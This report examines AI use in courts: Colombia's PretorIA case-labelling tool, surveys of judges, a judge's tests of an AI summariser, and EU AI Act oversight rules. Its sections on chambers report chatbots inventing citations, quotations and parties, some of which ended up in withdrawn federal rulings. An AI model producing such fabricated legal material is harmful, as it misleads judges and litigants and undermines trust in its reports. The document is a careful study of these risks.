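The justices also began receiving less information in 2003. Until then, each summary covered the earlier rulings, the evidence and any possible violation of the claimant's rights, and a unit of three lawyers then advised the justices. That year the court's presidency removed the lawyers and cut the required summary to the file number, the parties' names and the right at stake. Assistants could still add details when a case struck them as interesting or urgent, so a beginner's judgment could determine whether a justice learned more than these basics.

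Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo argue that this made selection increasingly like random sampling. They point out that the least experienced people, who also left soonest, had the most responsibility for processing the files, and that the court could not learn from its results. It kept no information on its selection patterns, and rejected files went back to courts all over the country, where researchers could hardly recover them. The comparison to random sampling is plausible, but it is an interpretation, because the study didn't test how random the choices were.

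The court tightened its rules in 2015, after an allegation that one of its justices had accepted bribes to influence which cases it selected. A new unit, with a coordinator and one member from each justice's office, had to oversee and approve the students' work and monitor the summaries every day. By then the summaries again covered the facts, the earlier proceedings, the legal issues and the student's own conclusions.

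The 2025 rules keep the unit but weaken its role. It now standardises the format of the summaries and proposes training for the students, but its listed functions no longer include approving their work or checking it daily. Individual offices may still do both. The rules provide less central supervision of the people who first read the files, even though the number of files has more than doubled since 2019.

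Students are still part of the process. In a notice, the Corte Constitucional invites them to do the practical work for their degree, unpaid, in the office of Justice Vladimir Fernández Andrade. They can work remotely, and their tasks include processing the files that arrive for preselection.

### What a second look found

Insistences provide rare evidence about the files that a first reading passed over. Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo counted 2,072 insistences made from 2002 to 2006. The court selected 789 of these files, or 38 percent, compared with only 1 or 2 percent of tutelas overall.

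People insist on the cases that look strongest to them, so this doesn't mean that 38 percent of the rejected pile deserved review. The Ombudsman's office received 8,877 requests in those five years and took only 742 to the court, which accepted 279. But the court had at first excluded all 789 files, and it reversed that decision after someone gave it a reason to look more closely. That is about 158 cases a year, when the court seldom issued more than 1,000 tutela rulings annually.

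Some of these reversals may reflect a change of justices rather than an assistant's mistake, since a different pair could be on duty when the insistence arrived. But offices put far more work into an insistence than into a first reading, so it isn't surprising that they found cases the first reader had missed.

The justices themselves filed most of the insistences. A claimant without a lawyer may not know the procedure exists, and has only 15 days to persuade an official to use it. The check therefore works best for well-informed people, and it can't show how many good cases remain among the files for which nobody filed an insistence.

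### Where the speed claims come from

PretorIA began with Prometea, a system that the public prosecutor's office of Buenos Aires has used since 2017. Juan Corvalán, a prosecutor, directed the University of Buenos Aires laboratory that developed it. In 2018 he visited the Colombian court, where tutela files were piled high in the corridors, and proposed a test.

The test lasted from November 2018 to January 2019. The laboratory announced that Prometea had analysed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and suggested the 32 most urgent. That speed, about 17 rulings a second, is believable for software, but it doesn't show whether any of the other 1,984 were urgent. The court's own list of results was much more sober and included poor data, difficulty processing ordinary language, questions about who owned the code, and variables that might introduce bias.

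An article from Universidad del Rosario (2026), the Bogotá university that managed the project, still introduces PretorIA with Prometea's results, taken from a 2020 study for the Inter-American Development Bank. Saavedra and Upegui quote another claim, from the laboratory's website, about notices that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights sends to governments.

| Task | Before Prometea | With Prometea | What the figures measure |
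|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a public tender document | 90 minutes | 1 minute | Producing a document |
| Requests to send a case to trial | 167 days | 38 days | Time from start to finish |
| Prosecutors' legal opinions | 3 months | 5 days at most | Time from start to finish |
| More than 100 notices to governments | 2 to 3 working days | Under 2 minutes | Producing documents |

None of these figures measures how long a person spends reading a file. Suppose a legal opinion takes two hours of work but waits in a queue for 88 days. If software helps the office clear its queue, the total time may fall to five days, but the work saved on that opinion can't exceed two hours. The figures for producing documents also leave out the time somebody must spend checking a draft, even one produced in a minute.

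The Argentine prosecutors also had a different job, which was to propose a solution near the end of a case. Prometea compared the case with earlier ones and could draft an opinion, which the prosecutor only had to sign if he or she agreed. Much of the time saved presumably came from not having to write the opinion. The Colombian court wanted help choosing cases at the beginning, and it abandoned the predictive function. PretorIA doesn't draft opinions, so it can't save that writing time.

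Publicity obscured this difference. In March 2019, a professor at Universidad del Rosario told the legal newspaper Ámbito Jurídico that the Colombian court was the first supreme court to apply Prometea "in an active, executive manner". By then the court had finished a short test but had not chosen a developer. It later considered five proposals, then returned to the Buenos Aires laboratory for a new tool.

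Private organisations helped pay for the work through an alliance led by the university. Contributors included two large banks, the oil company Ecopetrol and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce. Some of them could become defendants in a tutela, so it matters that they had no say in the design and that the court's own staff defined the labels.

### How PretorIA labels a judgment

PretorIA starts with the lower-court judge's ruling. If the ruling arrives on paper, the software first converts a scan into text. It then checks the text against categories the court's staff chose, beginning with health cases, and stores the result. Users can see which labels a ruling has, search for every ruling with a certain combination of labels, or view statistics. The tool's "summary" is only a list of labels, unlike the paragraphs a language model would write.

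In the version that Saavedra and Upegui examined in late 2020, people wrote the rules for applying each label. Most recent AI instead learns from examples. Each rule checks for certain words and how they relate to each other. A hypothetical rule might apply the label "treatment outside the health plan" if "excluded" appears near "medicine" or "surgery", unless the same sentence mentions a different kind of exclusion.

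This makes mistakes easier to trace. If a judge writes that a drug "does not form part of the benefits", the hypothetical rule misses it, but staff can see why, add the phrase and rerun the program on every file. But somebody has to anticipate how hundreds of judges might express the same idea.

PretorIA also depends on what the lower judge chose to write, because the ruling is the tool's only source. Suppose the woman seeking the cancer drug submitted a letter from her doctor saying she had already tried the cheaper alternatives, and the judge ignored it. If the ruling doesn't mention the letter, no label can reflect it, though a student who opens the whole file could find it. This is a serious weakness in a process that exists partly to correct lower judges' errors.

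The advantage of using the ruling is that the parties don't write it, so a skilled lawyer can't easily trigger a favourable label by adding phrases to a claim, even if the court publishes its rules. The court has promised to publish the program's code, which would let outsiders look for badly written rules with little risk of helping anyone manipulate the selection.

### How much time it could save

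The court presented PretorIA publicly in July 2020 but still hadn't put it into service that December, when Saavedra and Upegui finished their research. They could therefore report only the expected time savings. They thought the tool would probably improve efficiency because a computer processes text faster than a person does. They also proposed sensible ways to measure the improvement, such as timing students as they prepare summaries with and without the tool.

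Students may still need most of their time for work that PretorIA doesn't do. Suppose a student spends six minutes on a file, two of them searching for the main issue and four judging the case and writing the summary. Even perfect labels could save at most two minutes. If the student spends half a minute checking the labels, they save a minute and a half, or 25 percent. The same students could handle a third more files. But the number of files arriving each day rose by 133 percent between 2019 and August 2026.

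The backlog doesn't prove that PretorIA failed, since a useful tool could easily have fallen behind such an increase. There is also no good evidence that it succeeded. The 2026 article from Universidad del Rosario gives speed figures for Argentina but none for Colombia.

It is also unclear how much the court uses PretorIA in late 2026. Erick Rincón Cárdenas, the law dean at Universidad del Rosario, speaks of it in the present tense in that article, which gives no number of users or labelled files. The court's 2025 selection rules allow but don't require offices to use data from its "technological tools" when they preselect cases, and the rules don't name PretorIA.

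Other parts of Colombia's justice system have published just as little. The prosecution service began installing IBM's Watson Explorer in 2017 to find links between criminal cases, and Universidad del Rosario found no public statistics on its use or success. The service also predicted that a tool for rating the risk of reoffending could cut crimes by repeat offenders by 25 percent, but it has since suspended the tool. A court that wants reliable figures has to plan the measurement before it installs the software, as the team behind the Default Assistant intends to do with its year-long study in Los Angeles.

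### Who selects when software labels

Rincón describes PretorIA as selecting cases according to the judge's criteria, but adds that it only supports an administrative step and doesn't replace a judge's decision. The Constitutional Court, however, has held that selection is a judicial act, not an administrative one. Saavedra and Upegui describe a smaller role for the program, in which it labels rulings and people choose among them.

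The software's influence depends on whether staff read the files that have no label of interest. Suppose a month's batch contains 40,000 files. If students read them all and use the labels only to find the right passage sooner, they keep the effective authority they had before. If they open only the 6,000 files with certain labels, the rules behind the labels determine the outcome of the other 34,000, and much of the students' authority has passed to the staff who wrote those rules, perhaps years earlier.

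Labels could also return some authority to the justices. Without a search tool, a justice learns about most files only if an assistant thinks they are worth a summary. A justice who had one could search for every ruling in which a judge refused a wheelchair to a child, and find cases that the students had passed over. The search could also show a pattern across 300 files, which is hard to notice when dozens of students each see a few of them. Under the 2025 rules, the selection unit must report interesting cases found with the court's tools, and the two justices may choose cases that reveal a widespread violation of rights.

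The best argument for PretorIA may be that it gives the court a second check on incoming cases, rather than that it saves time. The court told Saavedra and Upegui that it did not plan to remove the students or reduce their number. If the students keep reading without relying on the labels, they and PretorIA can each flag cases the other missed. If the court instead uses the labels to decide what students read, it saves more time but loses the second check.

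### Checking the files that nobody picked

The court's technical team planned to label a new group of rulings by hand from time to time and compare the results with PretorIA's. This is a good test of whether the labels are correct, but it can't show whether the court is missing important cases, because a program could apply every label correctly and still have no label for the problem that makes a case important.

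Preset categories are most likely to miss new problems, because nobody can write a category for an issue that nobody has thought of. Yet raising a novel issue is one of the court's own criteria for selecting a case. A file with no labels may therefore deserve more attention than one with a familiar label, though staff in a hurry would probably give it less.

A random check of the rejected files, as in the earlier petition example, would have to be large here. In 2018, people filed 607,498 tutelas and the court preselected 1,492 for review, according to the Corte Constitucional's *ABECÉ de la Acción de Tutela*. At that rate, the court would preselect about 105 files from a batch of 42,957. Even if staff reread 3,000 of the rejected files and found no good cases, the court could still have missed as many as 43 while finding 105.

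The court could get a rough estimate of how many deserving cases were missed, with less work, by comparing what the students and the label search find. Suppose students who haven't seen the labels find 60 cases in a batch that senior lawyers agree deserve review. A label search of the same batch finds 50 such cases, including 40 of the students' 60, or two-thirds. If the search also found two-thirds of all the deserving cases, there were 75 in total. Together the students and the search found 70, so they missed about five.

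That estimate assumes that a case the students miss is no harder for the software to find. Some cases are hard for both, such as one where the lower judge left out the decisive fact and the student had three minutes to look for it. The number of missed cases would then be higher than five, so the court should treat the estimate as a minimum and still read some of the rejected files in full.

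## What judges report, and what went wrong in chambers

Judges and their staff also use AI on their own initiative, without a court-wide system like PretorIA. Outsiders see little of what happens in a judge's office, which American courts call chambers. The evidence comes from surveys and interviews, one judge's tests of a tool, and a few rulings with mistakes so obvious that lawyers complained.

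### What federal judges say they do

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, reports on a short survey emailed in December 2025 to 502 US federal judges chosen at random from 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily.

The most common task was legal research, which 30 percent reported, while 15.5 percent used AI to review documents, such as by searching or asking questions about them. Few reported using it for tasks closer to the ruling. Of 110 judges, five used AI to "inform decisions", two to make them and two to draft documents filed in cases. The list of tasks had no separate entry for sorting incoming cases, so the survey can't show how many judges use AI triage. It also didn't cover how much time AI saved.

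The margin of error is about nine percentage points, but the 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger source of doubt. If only 40 percent of them had used AI, the true share for the whole sample would be 45 percent. Judges interested in AI could have been more likely to reply, or those who had used it could have stayed away because they worried about admitting it.

Some of the judges who replied gave inconsistent answers. Of the 56 who ticked "I don't use AI in my work", 15 had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who did so every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot or used the tools too rarely to count them. Some may also not think of an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as AI.

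### What they say about their staff

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves. About 40 percent said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and 45 percent said that nobody else there used it. These answers are less reliable than the judges' answers about their own use, because a judge may not know when a clerk uses AI, and a few wrote that they had no idea. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to exaggerate it.

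| Rule for staff | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7% |
| Permitted | 26% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 18% |
| Formally prohibited | 20% |
| No official policy | 24% |
| Nobody else works in chambers | 5% |

Judges differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. One judge with a formal ban lets clerks use AI for research in Westlaw, a legal database, and one who permits and encourages AI forbids it for writing orders, so a new intern could easily misunderstand either rule.

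Some judges described near misses. One said that a clerk, after writing a memo, asked an AI program for one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A third, with 3,500 to 5,500 open cases at any time, expected to miss fake citations in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out.

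One judge worried that when editing an employee's work, they might miss a nuance they would have caught by doing the work themselves. The judge thought AI multiplied that risk.

### Twelve British judges

For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three hour-long group discussions in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five UK Supreme Court justices. Twelve volunteers can't represent a whole judiciary, but they explained their reasoning at greater length than a five-minute survey allows.

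The Supreme Court justices described a much smaller role for junior staff than clerks have at the US Supreme Court. An assistant may research the law or prepare a chronology, but one justice said they then go to the cases and documents themselves. Most justices said they write their own judgments. If they work as they describe, an AI chronology would probably do limited harm, because the judge would still see the documents behind it.

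One participant wanted to hand over more of the work and was "absolutely certain" that AI could save 10 percent of their time by briefly summarizing the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. The judge would then see the AI's view first. In the guilt experiments, participants made the worst initial judgments under that arrangement.

Judges' opinions on AI summaries of the facts depended on the level of court. In an appeal, a lower court has usually settled the facts already, and one judge found it "extremely tedious" to set them out again. A judge from the county court, which hears cases for the first time, called finding the facts the main part of the job and wanted humans to keep doing it. The distinction is sensible, but it would rule out AI summaries in many of the busy courts that most want them.

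Several judges had lost confidence in AI after asking it about cases they knew well. In one instance, the program invented citations and stated the opposite of what the court had decided, in language that sounded right. The judge noticed only because they already knew the answer. Another judge had found Microsoft's Copilot bad at summarising documents and wouldn't trust it with anything unfamiliar, although a summary is of little use to a judge who already knows the file.

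Some judges also feared that people would stop opening the source documents. Judges browsing a file sometimes come across a document that doesn't fit their understanding of the case, and they may miss it if they read only a summary. Another judge made the opposite point, that someone searching a file already half expects an answer and may notice only what supports it, while AI has no information about what the judge expects. Both could be right, which is a reason for judges to read the file first and then use software for a second search.

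### Why asking can't reveal automation bias

Judges usually can't report their own automation bias, because they decide each case only once and so can't know what they would have decided without the machine. A wrong answer also doesn't feel like an error to a judge who has accepted it.

Suppose the judge in the $4,200 debt case uses an AI research tool to look up how long the plaintiff had to sue. The tool gives six years instead of four and cites a real case about a different kind of contract. The judge confirms that the case exists and grants the claim. The tool's error changed who won, but in a survey this judge could honestly report using AI for legal research, always verifying its output and never letting it inform a decision.

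Judges probably seem more careful in their own accounts than they are, because they can remember catching an obvious fake citation but not the plausible mistakes they never noticed. In the federal survey, almost every judge who commented on checking insisted that staff must verify AI output, but it is much less clear what they meant by "verify". Confirming that ten cited cases exist takes a few minutes, while finding an eleventh that the tool missed requires fresh research.

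Surveys can still show which tools judges have, which tasks they use them for and whether staff know the rules. A better survey could ask judges about the last AI summary they used, including how many of its citations they opened, and researchers could compare the answers with the software's logs. Even then, the results would show how much judges check the summaries, but not how much the summaries influence their decisions.

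One of the British judges proposed giving AI to a randomly chosen half of the judges and comparing how often higher courts heard appeals from their rulings. Others objected that collecting enough data would take 500 years. The trial in Pakistan was quicker, but the rarity of appeals was a problem there too.

### Clerks and interns against software

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the American survey, has tested AI in his own chambers. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a trial about a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He loaded the material into Merlin, a program that searches a closed set of documents and uses a language model to answer questions about them.

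Rodriguez asked his law clerks and interns to summarise parts of the testimony and track their time. By a common rule of thumb, an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages an hour, so 5,000 pages would take 200 hours. Merlin responded within seconds, while his staff took "much longer" than the rule suggests, which he attributes to their wanting to be exact.

Rodriguez gives no exact times, and the tasks differed. In the example he prints, an intern described how kerbside voting works from one witness's testimony on one day of the trial. Merlin answered the same question from the testimony of several witnesses, so it had more to cover but also more material to choose from.

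The few seconds also don't include the time needed to check the answer. Merlin's answer contains about ten references to the record, so a clerk who spent a minute checking each would need about ten minutes. That would still be fast if the alternative were reading several hundred pages.

Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and more suitable for copying into a ruling, while Merlin's was a good starting point for finding evidence. The intern's summary states that kerbside voting could take 45 minutes or more and that the new law required a voter's helper to sign an oath. Merlin's answer mentions neither fact, although Merlin had the whole transcript, but it does include the point that kerbside voting is as secure as voting indoors. A judge who read only Merlin's answer would learn less about the burden on voters, even if all its references were accurate.

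### A judge's suspicion about the briefs

After publishing his own ruling on part of the case, Rodriguez asked Merlin to draft one on the same issue, a restriction on paid canvassing near postal ballots. Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant.

The plaintiffs wanted the court to review the restriction under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and the state wanted a more lenient one. Merlin chose the plaintiffs' test, as Rodriguez had, but Rodriguez suspects that it did so "simply because they filed more briefs than the defendants". If so, the program reached the judge's answer for a legally irrelevant reason, and in another case the same bias would favour whichever side could afford to file more briefs.

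He didn't test this suspicion, though a court easily could. It could run the same request with three sets of briefs: the originals, equal numbers from each side, and a set with extra copies of the state's briefs. If the extra copies changed which legal test the program chose, the number of briefs would probably be the reason. Each version would need several runs, because a model can also change its answer by chance.

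Rodriguez then used a much more detailed prompt to ask only for facts, and called the results impressive. They included specific, accurate examples of groups that had cancelled events or stopped helping voters. But Rodriguez had asked for examples of confusion about the restriction and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and hadn't asked for evidence that the groups had carried on as before.

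That did no harm here, because Rodriguez had already decided the case and knew which facts he needed. He acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the prompt. If an intern wrote the same prompt before the judge had formed a view, the judge would receive well-sourced evidence for one side, and the intern might not realise that the prompt was the reason.

Rodriguez wrote in 2025 that he did not use generative AI to draft orders filed in a case. By April 2026 he was using it to draft rulings as well as timelines, according to *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). A judge can still decide everything before drafting with AI. But judges' use of AI can change so quickly that a survey from one year is a poor guide to the next.

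### Two early drafts become court orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the mistakes. The CorMedix opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier rulings. It also stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. The Mississippi order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case.

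The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, asked both judges for an explanation. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied in letters that give similar accounts.

| | CorMedix opinion | Mississippi order |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help draft the order by pulling together public information from the case record |
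| Step skipped | The usual review in several stages, including citation checks | The same |
| Who noticed | Defence lawyers | The defendants, represented by the state's attorney general |
| Time before withdrawal | 23 days | 3 days |
| What the judge changed | A written ban on generative AI for opinions and orders, and a stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

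Neals had already banned generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, but he had told his staff only in conversation. The intern also broke a law school rule and told nobody. Wingate's letter mentions no earlier rule against what his clerk did. The clerk's task was closer than the intern's to an AI summary, because the program was supposed to condense what was already in the court's record.

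Both judges blame the release of an early draft, but neither explains who entered it in the record or whether he had read it himself. Their letters are the only detailed accounts, and both men had an interest in presenting the failure as an unusual slip. In a speech the committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the senator replied that a lawyer couldn't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

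Both chambers formally required human review, but it didn't happen in practice. Adding more review doesn't help when a draft can become an order without being reviewed. Suppose 1,000 drafts each contain a serious error, and three reviewers in turn each catch 80 percent of the errors that reach them. About eight errors would remain. If staff also release one draft in 200 by mistake before any review, another five errors would get through. A fourth reviewer would reduce the eight to fewer than two, but the five would remain.

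Courts would therefore do better to make an unreviewed draft impossible to release, for example by having the filing system require the judge's approval. Wingate's printed cases may help, because a draft without them attached is visibly unfinished. They would do less to prevent mistakes like those in his first order, most of which concerned people and facts. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to catch a party who doesn't exist.

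### Did the AI change the result?

The false quotations probably didn't determine the outcome in the CorMedix case. Judge Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. This isn't a strong test, though, because he had already committed himself in public. A ruling by a judge who had never seen the first version would have been a better test.

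Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) reports that lawyers in another lawsuit had relied on the opinion, and their opponents had to warn the judge in that case that it contained inaccuracies. Courts have reason to trust a published ruling more than a lawyer's brief, so they may check its quotations less carefully.

Wingate wrote that the errors in his order didn't affect its core legal reasoning or the final judgment. He later issued a longer-lasting injunction against parts of the same law. On 22 October 2026, the regional federal appeals court set that injunction aside and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). According to Robinson's headline, Wingate's orders had also cited a nonexistent case. The Senate committee's list of errors doesn't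 include a nonexistent case, so the first complaint may have been incomplete.

### Errors that nobody reports

These cases show how a check can fail, but not how often. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many orders judges prepare with AI and how many of those contain mistakes, and nobody has either number. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it doesn't even keep a systematic national count of cases in which judges took action over suspected AI use in court filings.

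The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. In both withdrawn rulings, the losing side had lawyers with a strong reason to read every line. A third error lasted longer. According to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025), a Georgia judge signed an order that relied on fake cases, and nobody corrected it until an appeals court saw it.

Suppose 100 orders contain serious AI errors, 60 in contested cases and 40 in default judgments. If lawyers notice half of the errors in the contested cases and nobody notices the rest, the public learns of 30 errors, all from contested cases. Default judgments would then seem to have no problem, even though they are the cases in which a defendant most needs the court to check.

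Omissions in AI summaries are even less likely to become public than invented quotations. A ruling based on an incomplete summary would cite only real documents, and any error might look like an ordinary mistake.

The involvement of an intern and a law clerk shows that a judge can't control the use of AI in chambers only by deciding whether to use it personally. A judge could truthfully answer "never" in a survey and still sign a draft that an intern had researched with ChatGPT. Their involvement doesn't show that junior staff are more careless with AI than judges. Junior staff do most of the research and early drafting in many chambers, so most errors would start with them even if they were just as careful.

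### Who seems to be deciding

Outsiders can rarely see how a judge used AI, so public confidence depends partly on what people are told. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia examined whether people see machine-led proceedings as less fair than human-led ones. Later experiments tested whether giving a human the final say removes the difference.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of a talk, that some participants learned the human had reviewed the matter thoroughly, and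 others that the review was brief.

Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human review makes a bad automated process seem legitimate.

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a study with a less favorable result, in which people had less trust in judges who used AI than in judges who relied on their own expertise. That study measured trust in the judge, while the newer experiments measured the perceived fairness of the procedure. People might reasonably think a judge followed a fair procedure and still have less faith in the judge's ability.

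Neither result shows who decides. Suppose a tool gives each of two judges 20 wrong recommendations. One judge reads every file and rejects 15 of them, while the other skims the recommendations and rejects one. Both judges have the same formal authority, and the public may consider their courts equally fair if both announce that a human judge reviews all AI advice. But if the second judge would have decided all 20 cases correctly alone, the tool determined the result in 19 of them.

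Participants in these experiments knew how thorough the review was, whereas a litigant usually knows only that a judge signed the order. Researchers could test whether people care about effective authority by also telling some participants that the judge would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily. If their fairness ratings then fell to the level for the algorithm alone, that would suggest people had valued the human reviewer because they assumed the reviewer could change the result.

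## What the rules on human oversight require, and whether they can work

Lawmakers and senior judges have mostly responded to worries about AI in court by requiring a person to oversee it. They rarely explain how that person should notice a wrong label or an omission from a summary. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most rules by naming automation bias as a danger, but the duty it creates is narrow and hard to enforce.

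The Act sorts AI systems by their intended purpose. Courts may use high-risk systems, but the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to document each one and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. For the uses that include courts, the date is now 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay to an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The date was moved partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October only one had appeared, on quality management.

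### Where sorting ends and judging begins

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes purely administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed tool if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people.

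A provider can't take a tool out of the high-risk category by adding a person to review its output, though courts often present such review as the reason a tool is safe. Only the tool's purpose and tasks count, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft in May and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines aren't binding, as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

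The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts, and the full draft adds the one about summaries.

| What the software does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Assigns cases to judges by specialism and workload | Not on the high-risk list |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence, or finds passages in it | Not on the list |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | On the list, but exempt |
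| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft doesn't address | On the list, but exempt |
| Recommends whether a case is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
| Identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text | Likely to be high-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small or undisputed money claims | High-risk |

A sorter is therefore exempt if it sorts by type, but probably not if it sorts by merit. The invented label from the $4,200 debt case, "Undefended debt claim. No defects found. Position 212 of 340", contains both kinds of sorting. A tool that produced only "Undefended debt claim" would probably be exempt. "No defects found" is closer to a view on the merits, unless the tool checks only technical points such as an unpaid fee. The queue position is harmless if it reflects order of arrival. But the European Commission considers that scoring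 or ranking material, or marking it as "useful" or "less useful", probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output influences a decision. A European version of the Default Assistant would therefore be high-risk. Its page search might be exempt on its own, but the tool also determines whether the plaintiff has met each legal requirement.

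Summaries are harder to classify. One that picks out the legal issues is likely to be high-risk, but a chronology isn't on the list, because the Commission assumes that it only organises material "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions" from it. That assumption is doubtful, because choosing which events to include involves evaluating which ones matter. A chronology of the debt case could leave out the last payment just as easily as a summary could.

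The exemption for sorting by type has a similar weakness. Suppose staff at a European court gradually stop opening files that lack certain topic labels, a risk that PretorIA also poses. The labels then determine the outcome of those files, but the program's intended purpose hasn't changed. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, and a provider that knew of the court's habit would struggle to argue that the labels had no influence. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. But providers assess their own systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority has to check the assessment before a system is sold.

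Ordinary chatbots raise a further problem, because their developers may never have intended them for courts. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who puts one to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. A court could prepare for those duties if it officially adopted a chatbot to summarise files, but an intern who pastes a file into one at home won't have prepared for them.

### A duty to make people aware

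The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output. This applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits most court tools. The provider of a program exempt under Article 6(3) has no such duty, even if users trust the program too much.

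Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls mainly on the wrong party. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but over-reliance also depends on how tired and conscientious users are, how much work they have, and whether anyone holds them to account, and the court controls much of that. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making staff aware of automation bias. That is a reasonable reading, but it isn't explicit in the text.

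In Los Angeles, for instance, the developers of the Default Assistant can put a page citation next to every finding, but they can't extend the four minutes that research attorneys have for each case. If the attorneys stop opening the citations because the backlog has grown, on-screen warnings won't help much.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will think they can meet the duty just by giving notice, with a sentence such as "Users may rely too heavily on this system." They argue that this isn't enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. It would be more useful to give staff ten practice files with planted errors and show them how many of the errors they missed. Seeing their own mistakes would give them a better reason to be careful than reading a warning.

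The duty covers only one kind of mistake. The Act doesn't mention people's tendency to reject correct advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. Providers might then design tools that encourage people to disagree with them, and some of the resulting mistakes would harm the people whose cases are being decided. The bail records show that this could happen, since most judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

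### Why a breach is hard to prove

A regulator who wants to enforce the duty has to show that people over-relied on the tool. A single decision rarely proves this, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. In the invented trial of 200 default requests, the tool was wrong in 20 cases, and in those cases staff made four mistakes without it and ten with it. If a defendant can show that staff using the tool missed a defect in one of those 20 cases, the chance that the tool caused the mistake is about six in ten, assuming that wrong advice never helped anyone reach the right answer. That might satisfy a court that asks only what is more likely than not, but nobody would know the figure without the trial.

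Laux and Ruschemeier consider such experiments too expensive to run after every complaint. They expect courts to depend on psychologists who review how the oversight worked, using records such as when a person approved each output. If a log shows that a clerk approved 40 findings in ten minutes, each about a different 55-page file, the clerk can't have read the files. But if the clerk took two minutes over each finding, the log proves little, because it doesn't record what the clerk was reading.

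Judicial decisions pose a special problem, because no standard outside the legal process establishes the right answer. An appeal court can overturn a ruling, but its own judgment also comes from a legal process. A regulator would therefore do best to start with simple requirements with clear answers, such as deadlines.

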